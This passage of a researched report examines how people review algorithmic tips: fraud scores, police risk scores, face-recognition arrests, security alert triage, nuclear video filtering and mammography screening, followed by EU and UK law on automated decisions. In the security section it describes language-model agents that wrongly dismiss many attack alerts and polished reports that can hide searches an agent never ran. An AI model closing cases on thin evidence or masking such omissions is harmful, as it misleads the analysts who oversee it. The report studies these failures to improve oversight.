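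Responsibility also moved from developers, who answered for the alerts the model closed, to investigators, who answered for the alerts it only rated, although nobody had explained the ratings to them. The evidence comes from 23 interviews with staff in several departments, and the study did not compare the quality of decisions under the two versions. It does show that when a human decision replaces automatic closure, the machine can keep much of its influence while the blame shifts to the person.

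### Police officers who have to explain themselves

An English police force has used automated scores since 2016 to rank suspects and offenders by their risk of reoffending and the harm they might do. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven of the force's staff in 2018. They described checking scores against case files and sometimes rejecting a score. One woman had appeared on a list of the most wanted because police had arrested her, along with more than 20 others, in a murder inquiry, though she was never charged. An officer who did not recognise her name looked up the records and took her off the list.

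In another case, a high score led a colleague to reopen a report of a quarrel between two brothers. The history showed that one of them might well carry out a threat to stab the other. The officers who attended had missed this risk, and the police put stricter safeguards in place.

The same officers felt that ignoring a high score was risky for them personally. A chief inspector feared that after a future crime people would ask why nobody had acted on the warning. In meetings, officers had to justify their priorities with reference to the scores, especially when they went against the scores. An officer can point to the system if she acts on a score that turns out to be wrong, but has only her own judgement to defend if she dismisses one that turns out to be right. This gives her a reason to follow tips even when she can see all the evidence and is paying attention.

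Marciniak's interviewees were keen users put forward by the force, and they described their own behaviour. They probably checked more than the average officer did, or at least remembered doing so.

### Watching where analysts look

The most recent study, *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), recorded what people did instead of asking them. A unit of Britain's National Crime Agency searches a database of around 37,000 cases for sexual offences by the same stranger. Six of its analysts tested a tool that ranks past offences by how likely they are to have the same offender as a new one. Coloured cells beside each offence show how much five features, such as distance and similar behaviour, contributed to its rank. The analysts used the tool on real cases, for 16 sessions in total, while an eye-tracker followed their gaze.

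They looked most often at each offence's reference number, which they needed to find the full record in other databases. The tool also offered a grid of the offender's recorded behaviour, which contained no predictions and resembled the charts analysts already made by hand. They opened the grid 279 times, nearly always to compare the new offence with a single earlier one. They also noticed that one of the tool's charts showed wrong data, which the researchers had missed.

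This checking is desirable, but the amount varied widely. One analyst opened the grid 38 times in a single session. Another kept it open for 47 minutes in the first session, then opened it once in each of the next two, for less than 20 seconds each time. The second analyst may have checked other databases, which the eye-tracker did not cover, or started to trust the ranking. Average time on the grid fell by about a third after the first session, partly because the first case was more complicated.

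Woodhams and colleagues did not measure whether the analysts reached correct conclusions. They also chose cases in which at least one of the 20 offences the tool displayed was truly linked, so the study cannot show what analysts do when none of them is. Six volunteers under observation may also be more careful than analysts doing routine work.

### When a face match is "only a lead"

Many police forces have a rule that a face-recognition match is only a lead and that officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone. The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how officers can appear to follow this rule while defeating its purpose. Kashmir Hill reported the case in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (New York Times, 2020).

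In October 2018 a man stole five watches worth $3,800 from a shop. The following March, the Michigan State Police ran a blurred still from the security video through face-recognition software, which produced an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The report sent to Detroit stated that the result was only an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest. A detective then put the photograph in a set of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. The contractor, who had seen the theft only on video, picked Williams.

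Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During the interview, Williams held the still next to his face, and the detectives could see that it showed a different man. Prosecutors dropped the case. Williams later worked out that he had been driving home from work at the time of the theft and had posted a video from the car.

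The police had a face-recognition match and a person's identification, but both came from the same video. Face-recognition software looks for the faces most similar to the one in the image, so an innocent man it selects will tend to resemble the culprit. Asking someone who has seen only that image whether he looks like the culprit just tests the same resemblance again. Receipts, phone records or a fingerprint would have been new evidence because they don't depend on his appearance.

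Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules. Officers there may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They also need independent evidence that connects the person to the crime. This rule is better than one that calls a match "only a lead", because it specifies what the additional evidence must show.

The same sequence has continued elsewhere. In 2025 the New York Times reported that police in New York had arrested Trevis Williams, who is no relation, for indecent exposure after a face-recognition match and after the victim picked his photograph from a set. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away. Face-recognition software is very good at finding lookalikes, and even a witness who saw the culprit in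 person can mistake a close lookalike for him.

### How and when to show a tip

Gerlings and Constantiou suggest hiding the score from investigators. The bank's planners objected to losing it because they used it to put urgent alerts first, but they could still see it if only investigators were kept from it. The Colorado county similarly showed scores to the screening team but not to the people who visited homes. Neither study compared investigators who saw a score with others who did not, so the benefit of hiding it is plausible but unmeasured.

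Hiding the score also has drawbacks. An investigator loses information that should affect how much evidence she requires, and she may miss a warning like the one about the two brothers. If she receives only flagged cases, she still knows that the program flagged each one. An office can make her less certain by mixing in unmarked cases from its random slice.

Giving reasons for a tip is a popular alternative, and both the bank's staff and the crime analysts wanted reasons. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and describes explanations as having mixed and inconsistent effects on people's reliance and performance. Reasons can expose a mistake, as a list of the model's inputs might have done in Allegheny County. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that such a list might equally have persuaded workers not to open the original records, and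 they would then have missed more mistakes.

Sivaraman and colleagues tried replacing the single recommendation with separate pieces of information, such as unusual features of the case or what other doctors had done for similar patients. They watched 25 physicians use these to make difficult decisions about sepsis. The pieces affected reasoning in different ways, for example by prompting a physician to consider an alternative or resolve a contradiction. Physicians found the information most useful when it added to what they already knew. The study examined the physicians' reasoning, so it cannot show that patients would do better.

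None of the field studies above tested a summary written by a language model. Such a summary gives reasons for every tip, and it can be just as fluent when the tip is wrong. The finding that people can overrule a number from 1 to 20 may not carry over to a persuasive page of text.

Another option is to have the investigator record her own view before she sees the tip. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, discuss an earlier experiment in which participants judged how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. Participants were most accurate in the format where they recorded their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Even then, the advice sometimes misled them. Their first estimates were more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and in about a third of those the advice made their estimates worse. Recording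 a view first adds a step to every case, but it gives the office a record of how each tip changed the investigator's mind.

Noti and Chen added the idea of showing advice only when it would probably help. They trained a second program to predict, from the case and the person's first estimate, whether the algorithm would be closer to the truth than the person's estimate. In their experiment, 1,096 people recruited online always gave their own estimate first and could change it if advice appeared. Accuracy is one minus the average squared error, so a perfect score is 1. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

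| When advice appeared | Accuracy | Low-risk defendants rated high-risk | High-risk defendants rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| At random | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| When the second program expected it to help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it was in fact better (perfect knowledge) | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

Selective advice gave slightly better accuracy than constant advice and far fewer false accusations, but people missed half of the high-risk defendants. A tax office might accept that trade-off, but a child protection agency might not, because a miss could leave a child in danger.

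People also paid more attention to advice when it was rarer. They adopted it exactly in 74% of cases under the selective system and in 31% when it always appeared. Those who always saw it began to imitate the algorithm even in their first estimates. Participants without advice estimated a risk of zero about a tenth of the time, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never estimated zero, and people who always saw its advice almost stopped estimating zero themselves. An investigator who records her view before seeing each tip may therefore still become less independent over the years.

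These participants were not professionals, and they read short descriptions without being able to look for more evidence. The method would also be harder to use in an investigating agency. Noti and Chen could train their second program on what defendants did after release, but a tax office usually has only its auditors' findings. If earlier tips swayed the auditors, the program would be trained on findings biased towards confirming those tips.

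## What happens when there are more tips than people can check?

Suppose a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for intruders, has five analysts who each work eight hours a day. Together they have 2,400 minutes. If their detection software raises 400 alerts a day, they have six minutes for each alert. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, they can check only 80 of the 400.

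Each alert is a tip, and 20 of the 400 point to real attacks. Assume that 14 of those 20 are among the 80 highest-scoring alerts, and that an analyst recognises 90% of the attacks she checks properly but only 60% of those she checks in six minutes. The team has four choices.

| What the team does | Attacks that a person examines | Attacks found per day |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the 80 alerts with the highest scores | 14 | about 13 |
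| Gives every alert six minutes | 20 | 12 |
| Checks alerts in order of arrival and lets the rest wait | 4 | about 4 |
| Has a machine investigate all 400 and close 320 | 17 | about 15 |

The stricter cut-off gives analysts enough time to think, but nobody looks at the other 320 alerts. With six-minute checks, analysts find almost as many attacks, and every case would be recorded as decided by a person. But in six minutes an analyst can do little more than read the alert and its severity label, so she will often just accept the software's rating.

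Letting a backlog build is the worst choice, although it looks the most cautious because nobody has dismissed anything. The backlog grows by 320 alerts a day. After ten days it amounts to 40 days' work, and an intruder may have finished long before anyone opens the alert. Investigators end up checking cases in order of arrival, which is no better than picking them at random.

The last row assumes that the machine gathers enough extra evidence to put 17 attacks among the 80 alerts it leaves for people. If it used only the original scores, it would do no better than the cut-off. It would also record 320 alerts as harmless, which a cut-off does not do.

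### Reports that police cannot use

US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit whose CyberTipline passes reports to police. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed people throughout this system for the Stanford Internet Observatory's *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. They found that the volume of reports overwhelmed police, who often could not tell which of two similar reports would lead to a child in danger. Automatic reports could also take longer to act on, because police might need a warrant to open an image that no platform employee had viewed.

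In 2025, eight companies submitted more than 17 million reports, over 80% of the total, according to The Star's *Meta, Amazon, X.AI pressed by key US senator on child exploitation* (2026). The Record lists nearly 11 million from Meta, 3.6 million from TikTok and 1.1 million from Amazon AI Services. NCMEC told Senator Chuck Grassley that police could act on none of the Amazon reports. The Washington Times (2026) says this was because the reports didn't include a location or suspect.

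A report may concern a real crime and still be useless because it gives the investigator nowhere to start. She has to open it to find that out, so it takes up her time just as a false tip would. Hit rate does not capture this problem. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, NCMEC complained that platforms advertise how many reports they send without disclosing that millions lack basic information.

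In its reply to Grassley, Meta (2026) disputed NCMEC's account of its reporting but acknowledged several faults. Wider scanning of Instagram had produced many duplicate reports in mid-2025, and a technical error had attached gory images unrelated to child exploitation to some reports. Meta also uses a program to estimate whether someone who claims to be an adult is a child. Police had complained that Meta's reports did not explain this estimate well enough to persuade a judge to authorise a request for records. Meta now includes at least 30 messages in text-based reports, in case the child mentions their age.

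Routing also made a large difference to how many reports investigators received. In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC introduced a category for less urgent reports, which NCMEC was supposed to pass on for information only. Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that, because of a coding error, NCMEC was still sending them directly to the police task forces that investigate these crimes. According to Meta, correcting the error cut the number of reports the task forces received about matters other than abuse images by about 45%. Meta has an interest in blaming NCMEC, and the figure does not show how many of the reports that the task forces no longer receive were about serious cases.

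According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, NCMEC later wrote that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting and that police were receiving more reports they could act on. That is encouraging, but without a count of usable reports it is hard to say how much the overload has eased.

### Good reports can overload people too

The free program curl transfers data in phones, cars and televisions. Its maintainers first had trouble with bad security reports. From 2019 the project paid people who found security flaws. During 2025 many reporters began submitting text from language models about flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banning them did little because they could open new accounts. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026,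 as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

By April the invented flaws had almost disappeared, but the number of reports had doubled from the 2025 rate. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that maintainers confirmed 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the flood of AI reports. More of the remaining reports than before identified ordinary bugs. Almost all reporters now seemed to use AI, and most used it well. Ending the payments may have driven away people who were guessing, but the tools also improved over the same months, so the effect of that change is hard to isolate.

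According to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), the project was receiving more than one report a day in May, four to five times the 2024 rate. On one day that month Stenberg counted 18, as many as used to arrive in two months. Stenberg also finds that AI-assisted reports run to hundreds of lines, so each takes longer to read.

For every 100 reports it received in 2024, the project would now receive about 450. At the April hit rate, about 70 of these would be real vulnerabilities and 380 would not. A filter that removed all 380 would still leave the maintainers with more than four times as many vulnerabilities to fix as before, and fixing a vulnerability usually takes much longer than rejecting a made-up report. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg lists 22 fixes for the release due on 14 October 2026. The project moved that release to an earlier date because one of the flaws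 was significant.

Better tips don't relieve a team that already has more real cases than it can handle. curl's maintainers need more people or help with the repairs. They also can't safely leave the reports in a queue, because attackers can use the same tools to find the same flaws.

### Cutting 700 events to 11

Filtering works better when nearly all the material is uneventful. Inspectors from Euratom, which checks that nuclear material in the European Union stays in peaceful use, review thousands of hours of video from nuclear installations. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a new filter that reduced the events for close manual review from 700 to 11 in one six-month period.

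*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) explains how inspectors train software to recognise relevant activity in surveillance images. Each camera and area of interest gets its own model, because the relevant objects and activities differ between installations. A general vision model, already trained on other images, converts each picture into a set of features. A small classifier then learns from the inspectors' labels which features indicate a relevant activity. To save labelling time, the software chooses which images the inspectors label and extends their labels to other images.

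If the inspectors divided their time evenly among the events, they could spend more than 60 times as long on each of the 11 as on each of the 700. That would let them judge those 11 much better, provided the filter has not discarded the event that matters.

The Joint Research Centre says that the tool still spots everything relevant, and that inspectors and scientists tested the models at length. But it gives no count of missed events and doesn't explain how the testers looked for them. The 98% figure measures only the reduction in events to review, and discarding 98% of events at random would achieve the same reduction.

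To measure how many relevant events the filter misses, inspectors could review all 689 discarded events without knowing what the filter had decided. If they reviewed a random 100 and found nothing relevant, the 689 could still include as many as 18 relevant events at the usual 95% confidence level. They would have to repeat the test for other cameras, since each has its own model. Ordinary footage contains few or no attempts to divert nuclear material, so inspectors would need staged examples, including some in which the people on camera try to avoid notice.

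The filter leaves the conclusion to an inspector, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* advises. This report of a 2025 workshop at the agency concludes that AI can help review footage but cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

### One reader or two

A team can also give some cases less human attention rather than none. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which software first scored the images for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

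Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the new procedure needed 44% fewer readings. It found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, compared with 262 among 52,872 in the standard group. Its false-positive rate was 1.5%, compared with 1.4% in the standard group.

The trial also followed the women whom radiologists had cleared and counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which are a measure of what screening missed. There were 82 in the software group and 93 in the standard group, according to results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the results are good evidence that the saving did not lead to more missed cancers. Few investigating agencies could run the same test, because the cases they miss, such as undetected tax evasion, do not usually come to light later on their own.

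MASAI cannot show whether radiologists found the extra cancers because their time was better divided or because the images were marked, but it does support having one trained person look at every case where capacity allows. The five security analysts could spend three minutes on each alert, which would take 1,200 of their 2,400 minutes. The remaining time would allow 40 full checks of 30 minutes each, half as many as they could do if they skipped the short looks. A three-minute look at a computer alert may also reveal much less than a radiologist can see in a mammogram.

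### An agent that investigates first

Many security teams hope to save time by having a language model investigate. Such a system is called an agent if it can choose and use tools, such as log search, and decide what to do next based on each result.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built during 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. A typical alert might involve a computer on the campus network contacting a suspicious outside address. The agent retrieves the alert, looks up the address's reputation, searches the logs for the computer that contacted it, and finds out who owns that computer. It then drafts a report in the format the analysts already used. It can read the centre's systems but cannot change anything in them.

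Experienced analysts could use the agent for the last four months, and in more than 90% of the cases where they did, they reused its output in the report that closed the alert. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time, but this relies on analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. At that rate, a 30-minute check would take 15 to 21 minutes, and the five analysts could complete 114 to 160 a day, which would still leave most of the 400 unchecked.

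The original alert showed the analyst only that two machines had communicated. The agent's draft identifies the machines, describes what the logs contain and states whether the contact was harmless, in words she can paste into the record. If she agrees, the draft becomes the verdict. She can still reject it, but she is judging evidence that the agent selected, and if the agent never ran a search, the omission won't be obvious in a well-written report.

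Banstola and colleagues found that analysts were most willing to use reports they could easily verify, and added screenshots of each lookup to help them do so. The screenshots let an analyst catch an invented result, but she can catch a missing search only if she thinks of it herself. The 90% figure also doesn't separate reports that analysts checked and found correct from reports they accepted without checking.

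The agents' error rate matters more when nobody reads the reports on dismissed alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, including 225 related to the attack. Each agent started with one alert, could search the surrounding logs, and had to dismiss the alert or pass it to an analyst. Every design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%. At a 40% miss rate, agents would close eight of the 20 attacks in the earlier example before any analyst saw them.

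The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. Four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches returned nothing, although they may have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 but reversed 132. The agents also ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before passing it on, even though a dismissal ends the investigation.

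Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among four agents:

1. A strategist decides what evidence the case needs.
2. An executor runs the searches and adds the results to a permanent record.
3. Once the strategist has proposed a decision, an adversary challenges it without sharing the strategist's earlier reasoning.
4. A judge weighs the proposal and the challenge against the evidence, and can order another round of searches. It requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on.

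This arrangement missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other designs. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals without overturning a right one. Separating the challenge from the original reasoning seems to have helped for the same reason a second investigator should gather her own evidence.

The test was narrow, however. Two types of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and in this sample neither type fired on harmless activity. A fixed rule that forwarded every alert of those two types would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, beating all the agents. Nobody could have relied on that rule beforehand, but its success shows that a low overall miss rate is weak evidence that an agent can catch rarer attacks. Only two of the alerts concerned an intruder gaining greater control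 of a machine.

A company that builds such models reported a much less encouraging result. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested a small cybersecurity model and several others on tasks that included a queue of alerts with known attacks. Every model covered less than 8% of the labelled groups in that queue. The company's largest model, about 200 times the size of its smallest, reached only 7.8%, although it did well on many of the other tasks. The two studies set different tasks, so their miss rates are not comparable, but both give organisations reason to test an agent on their own alerts before letting it close any.

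### Closing cases only while fresh audits support it

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a rule for when a machine may close cases alone. A program scores each payment for fraud, and the bank can approve payments with low scores, block those with high scores, and send the rest to analysts. Deng argues that even a good ranking does not justify automatic decisions without recent evidence of how often they would be wrong, which comes from auditing a random sample of payments.

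In each period, the bank follows seven steps:

1. It draws payments for audit, giving each the same known chance.
2. It uses only the audits whose results have arrived, since fraud may take weeks to come to light.
3. For each range of scores that it might automate, it counts the audits and errors and calculates the audits' average age. It chooses the period they cover before looking at the errors.
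4. It calculates the highest error rate that is plausible given those counts, adds an allowance for age, and supports automation only if the total is within its limit.
5. It automates the widest supported range for approval and the widest for blocking.
6. If the two ranges overlap, it switches off automatic blocking.
7. It sends all other payments to analysts, and counts audits of automated payments as part of the same workload.

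The test in step 4 is:

U(k, n) + L × age ≤ α

U is the highest plausible error rate after k errors in n audits, with a correction for testing many ranges over many periods. L is the most that the error rate could rise per period, and α is the bank's limit. Strict limits require many audits. Even with no errors and only one range, a limit of 2% requires 149 audits at 95% confidence, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995.

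On one day in Deng's online payment data, the bank had 6,643 audits, on average 15 days old, which had found 85 errors. U was 1.906%, just within the limit of 2%, with L set to zero. The rule approved 2,777 payments automatically. Analysts had to decide another 490 and audit 308 of the automatic approvals, so they reviewed 798 of the 3,267 payments, or 24.4%. Of the automatic approvals, 1.48% later turned out to be fraudulent. If the bank had set L to allow for the error rate rising by even 0.007 percentage points a day, the range approved automatically would have failed the test.

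Over the whole test period, assuming no change in risk, the results for three sets of financial data were:

| Data | Cases decided automatically | Cases that people review, including audits |
|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| Card payments | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 81.3% | 43.1% |

More auditing reduces analysts' work only up to a point. For online payments, auditing 5% of cases left analysts with 27.0% of all cases to review, because the evidence from so few audits supported less automation. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%, because the audits themselves took up analysts' time. A team with enough capacity on average can still be overloaded at times. One able to review half of all card payments would have had enough capacity on average but too much work in 40.8% of the periods.

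The assumption about how quickly risk can rise matters most. Deng proves that without some limit on that rise, past audits cannot guarantee anything about current cases, and the bank cannot learn that limit from the data. If the bank assumes the error rate can rise each period by 2.5% of the maximum it accepts, the automated share falls to 5.4% for online payments. If it assumes 10%, nothing is automated in any of the three sets. Assuming too small a rise is dangerous. In one stress test, a rule that treated rising risk as stable wrongly permitted automation in up to 99.96% of trials.

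The study simulated the audits and the delays in their results, so it cannot show how the rule would perform in a working bank. Real analysts would also make mistakes in their audits. Still, the rule has a practical advantage over a fixed threshold because it returns cases to people when the evidence becomes too old or too limited. The bank then needs enough analysts to handle those cases.

### Sending cases to experts who already have a queue

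Waiting times can become long well before a team runs out of capacity. Suppose cases reach one expert at random times, and her checks vary widely around an average of 30 minutes. If ρ is the share of her time that the work takes up, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of

30 × ρ / (1 − ρ) minutes

At 80% the wait is two hours, and at 95% it is nine and a half hours. A case that is barely worth checking can therefore delay many others.

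Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include this delay in the decision to consult an expert. Their system is a form of learning to defer. A language model proposes an answer with a confidence level, for example by answering several times and counting how often it agrees with itself. The system then either accepts the answer or adds the case to the experts' queue. With h as the model's accuracy at that confidence level, the best rule is to defer when

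c × (1 − h) > M

Here c is the penalty for a wrong answer, and M is the penalty for adding one more case to the queue, including the delay it causes to later cases. Suppose c is 10 and the model is right 80% of the time, so accepting its answer carries an average penalty of 2. The case goes to an expert if the queue is short and M is 1, but the model's answer stands if the queue is long and M is 3. Identical cases can therefore be treated differently depending on the length of the queue.

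The system does not know h at first, and it learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. It therefore uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate:

1. It starts by assuming an accuracy of zero at every confidence level, which favours sending cases to experts.
2. As reviews come back, it calculates the lowest accuracy that is still plausible at each level.
3. It works out M from the current queue and the time remaining.
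4. It defers the case if the pessimistic accuracy is too low to justify accepting the answer.

In a run of 50,000 cases, if 18 of 20 answers at a given confidence level were right, the system would treat that level as only about 35% accurate. With 180 right out of 200, the estimate would rise to about 76%. Without such cautious estimates, a few lucky answers could lead the system to stop consulting experts at that level, and it would never get the reviews that could correct the mistake.

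Saketos and colleagues measure their method's extra loss compared with a system that knew every accuracy from the start. This extra loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases when the accuracies are clearly above or below the points at which the decision changes, and roughly with the square root of that number in the worst case. They also tested the method on mathematical and medical questions. Accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could answer each case before the next arrived, but it was essential for keeping losses low when the experts were slower.

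The model assumes that experts always give the correct answer, however long their queue, but the five analysts with six minutes per alert would sometimes be wrong. If people make more mistakes when they hurry, a long queue also makes deferring a case less useful, and the system learns from faulty reviews. An organisation that used this method would need to protect the time for each check and record when the system withheld a case from a person because of a long queue rather than the facts of the case.

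## Where does the law draw the line between advice and decision?

Suppose a benefits office's program flags a claimant for possible fraud because her bank balance has risen sharply. In one office, the tip opens an inquiry, and she keeps receiving her payments until an investigator reaches a conclusion. In another, the same tip stops her payments overnight, and an investigator opens the file eight weeks later. Most of the legal tests in Europe and the United States would treat the two offices differently, even though a person signs the final finding in both and both can therefore describe the program as advisory.

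### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Hildebrandt explains in Jotwell (2022) that the European Data Protection Board, which advises on the GDPR, treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes the right. An organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards.

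If the office keeps paying the claimant during the inquiry, the tip only opens that inquiry. The questions may be stressful, but she loses no entitlement, so opening the inquiry probably falls outside Article 22. The inquiry's final finding may fall within it. According to the board's guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the rule through token human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

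In the office that suspends payments, the claimant loses money she was due before any person is involved. Under the guidelines, denying a social benefit is a legal effect, and temporarily stopping one very likely is too. The suspension could still be legal if a national statute authorised it and protected the claimant's rights.

Criminal investigations come under a separate EU directive on police and prosecutors, which has its own rule on automated decisions. An office that passes suspected fraud to the police may therefore need to apply both sets of rules to the same file.

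### A score can be the decision

SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness, gave a lender a score, and the lender then refused the applicant a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only provided information and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

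The judges ruled this way because, if only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get a useful explanation from anyone. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it had not made.

The ruling creates a risk for the office that keeps paying. If its investigators end benefits in nearly every flagged case without gathering much evidence, a claimant could argue that the score decided her case weeks before anyone signed. It is unsettled how far that argument would succeed, because the ruling concerned a private contract and a score from another company, while the office runs its own program. A high rate of agreement also does not by itself show that investigators defer to the program, since those who check carefully will usually agree with a very accurate one.

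In February 2025 the court added a right to a usable explanation, in a case against the Austrian branch of the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn, in intelligible terms, which procedure and principles had actually produced the result from the data, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in access. From such an explanation, the benefits claimant would learn that the rise in her bank balance had caused the tip, and she could then show that the money was an inheritance.

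### Has the EU amended Article 22?

Article 22 still had its original wording in late November 2026, but an amendment was under discussion. The European Commission proposed it in 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the amendment would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The amendment would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it.

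EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early version from the Council, which represents the member states, because it appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but it restores at least part of one change by stating that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could take it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive.

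The Council of the EU settled its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that the European Parliament should agree its own position in February. Negotiations cannot begin before then, as the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap* (2026) confirmed on 24 November.

The wording on contracts matters to a bank or an insurer, but it would make little difference to either benefits office, because a claimant receives her payments under a statute rather than a contract.

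### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's behaviour, finances or other personal characteristics.

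The new wording makes it harder to rely on a signature, but the Act also permits more automation. An organisation may generally take significant decisions by machine if it tells people about them and lets them make their case, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data, so automatically suspending disability benefits would be harder to justify than automatically suspending payments to jobseekers.

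The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the rules, says in its guidance on AI that a reviewer must weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider the available data and any other relevant factors, and be able to go against it. Ministers can also make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement, so the boundary may change without a new Act.

The College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) advises police that the final decision should be made by a human "advised by AI" who knows its risks and limitations, not by the technology. The advice on risks is useful, but the rule about the final decision is easy to satisfy. The detectives who arrested Robert Williams in Detroit would have met it, because they took every step after the face match themselves.

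### Preparatory tasks and profiling under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of these includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system may qualify if it performs only "a preparatory task" for an assessment.

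Neither benefits office can use the exemption, because it never covers a system that profiles people, and giving each claimant a fraud score is profiling. A tipping system otherwise seems to fit the exemption's description well, because it selects files for someone else to assess. The office that keeps paying might still argue that its program only chooses which claims to check and does not evaluate eligibility. The office that suspends payments could hardly argue this, because its program withholds the benefit.

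The Act classifies systems by their purpose as well as their design, so similar programs can be subject to different requirements. A recital, which guides interpretation, states that systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities do not belong in the high-risk category for law enforcement. A program that ranks factories by injury rate would not normally profile people.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These requirements apply to the system's design and do not oblige anyone to examine each case before the system acts. An office that lets its system suspend payments without review could meet them and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

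The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for police and border control where it would be disproportionate. But if both people compare the same pair of photographs, their checks add no new evidence.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In June 2026 the EU formally adopted amendments that delay them, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. They will apply to listed uses such as benefits from 2 December 2027, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, and to AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate from 2 August 2028.

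### The "principal basis" test in the United States

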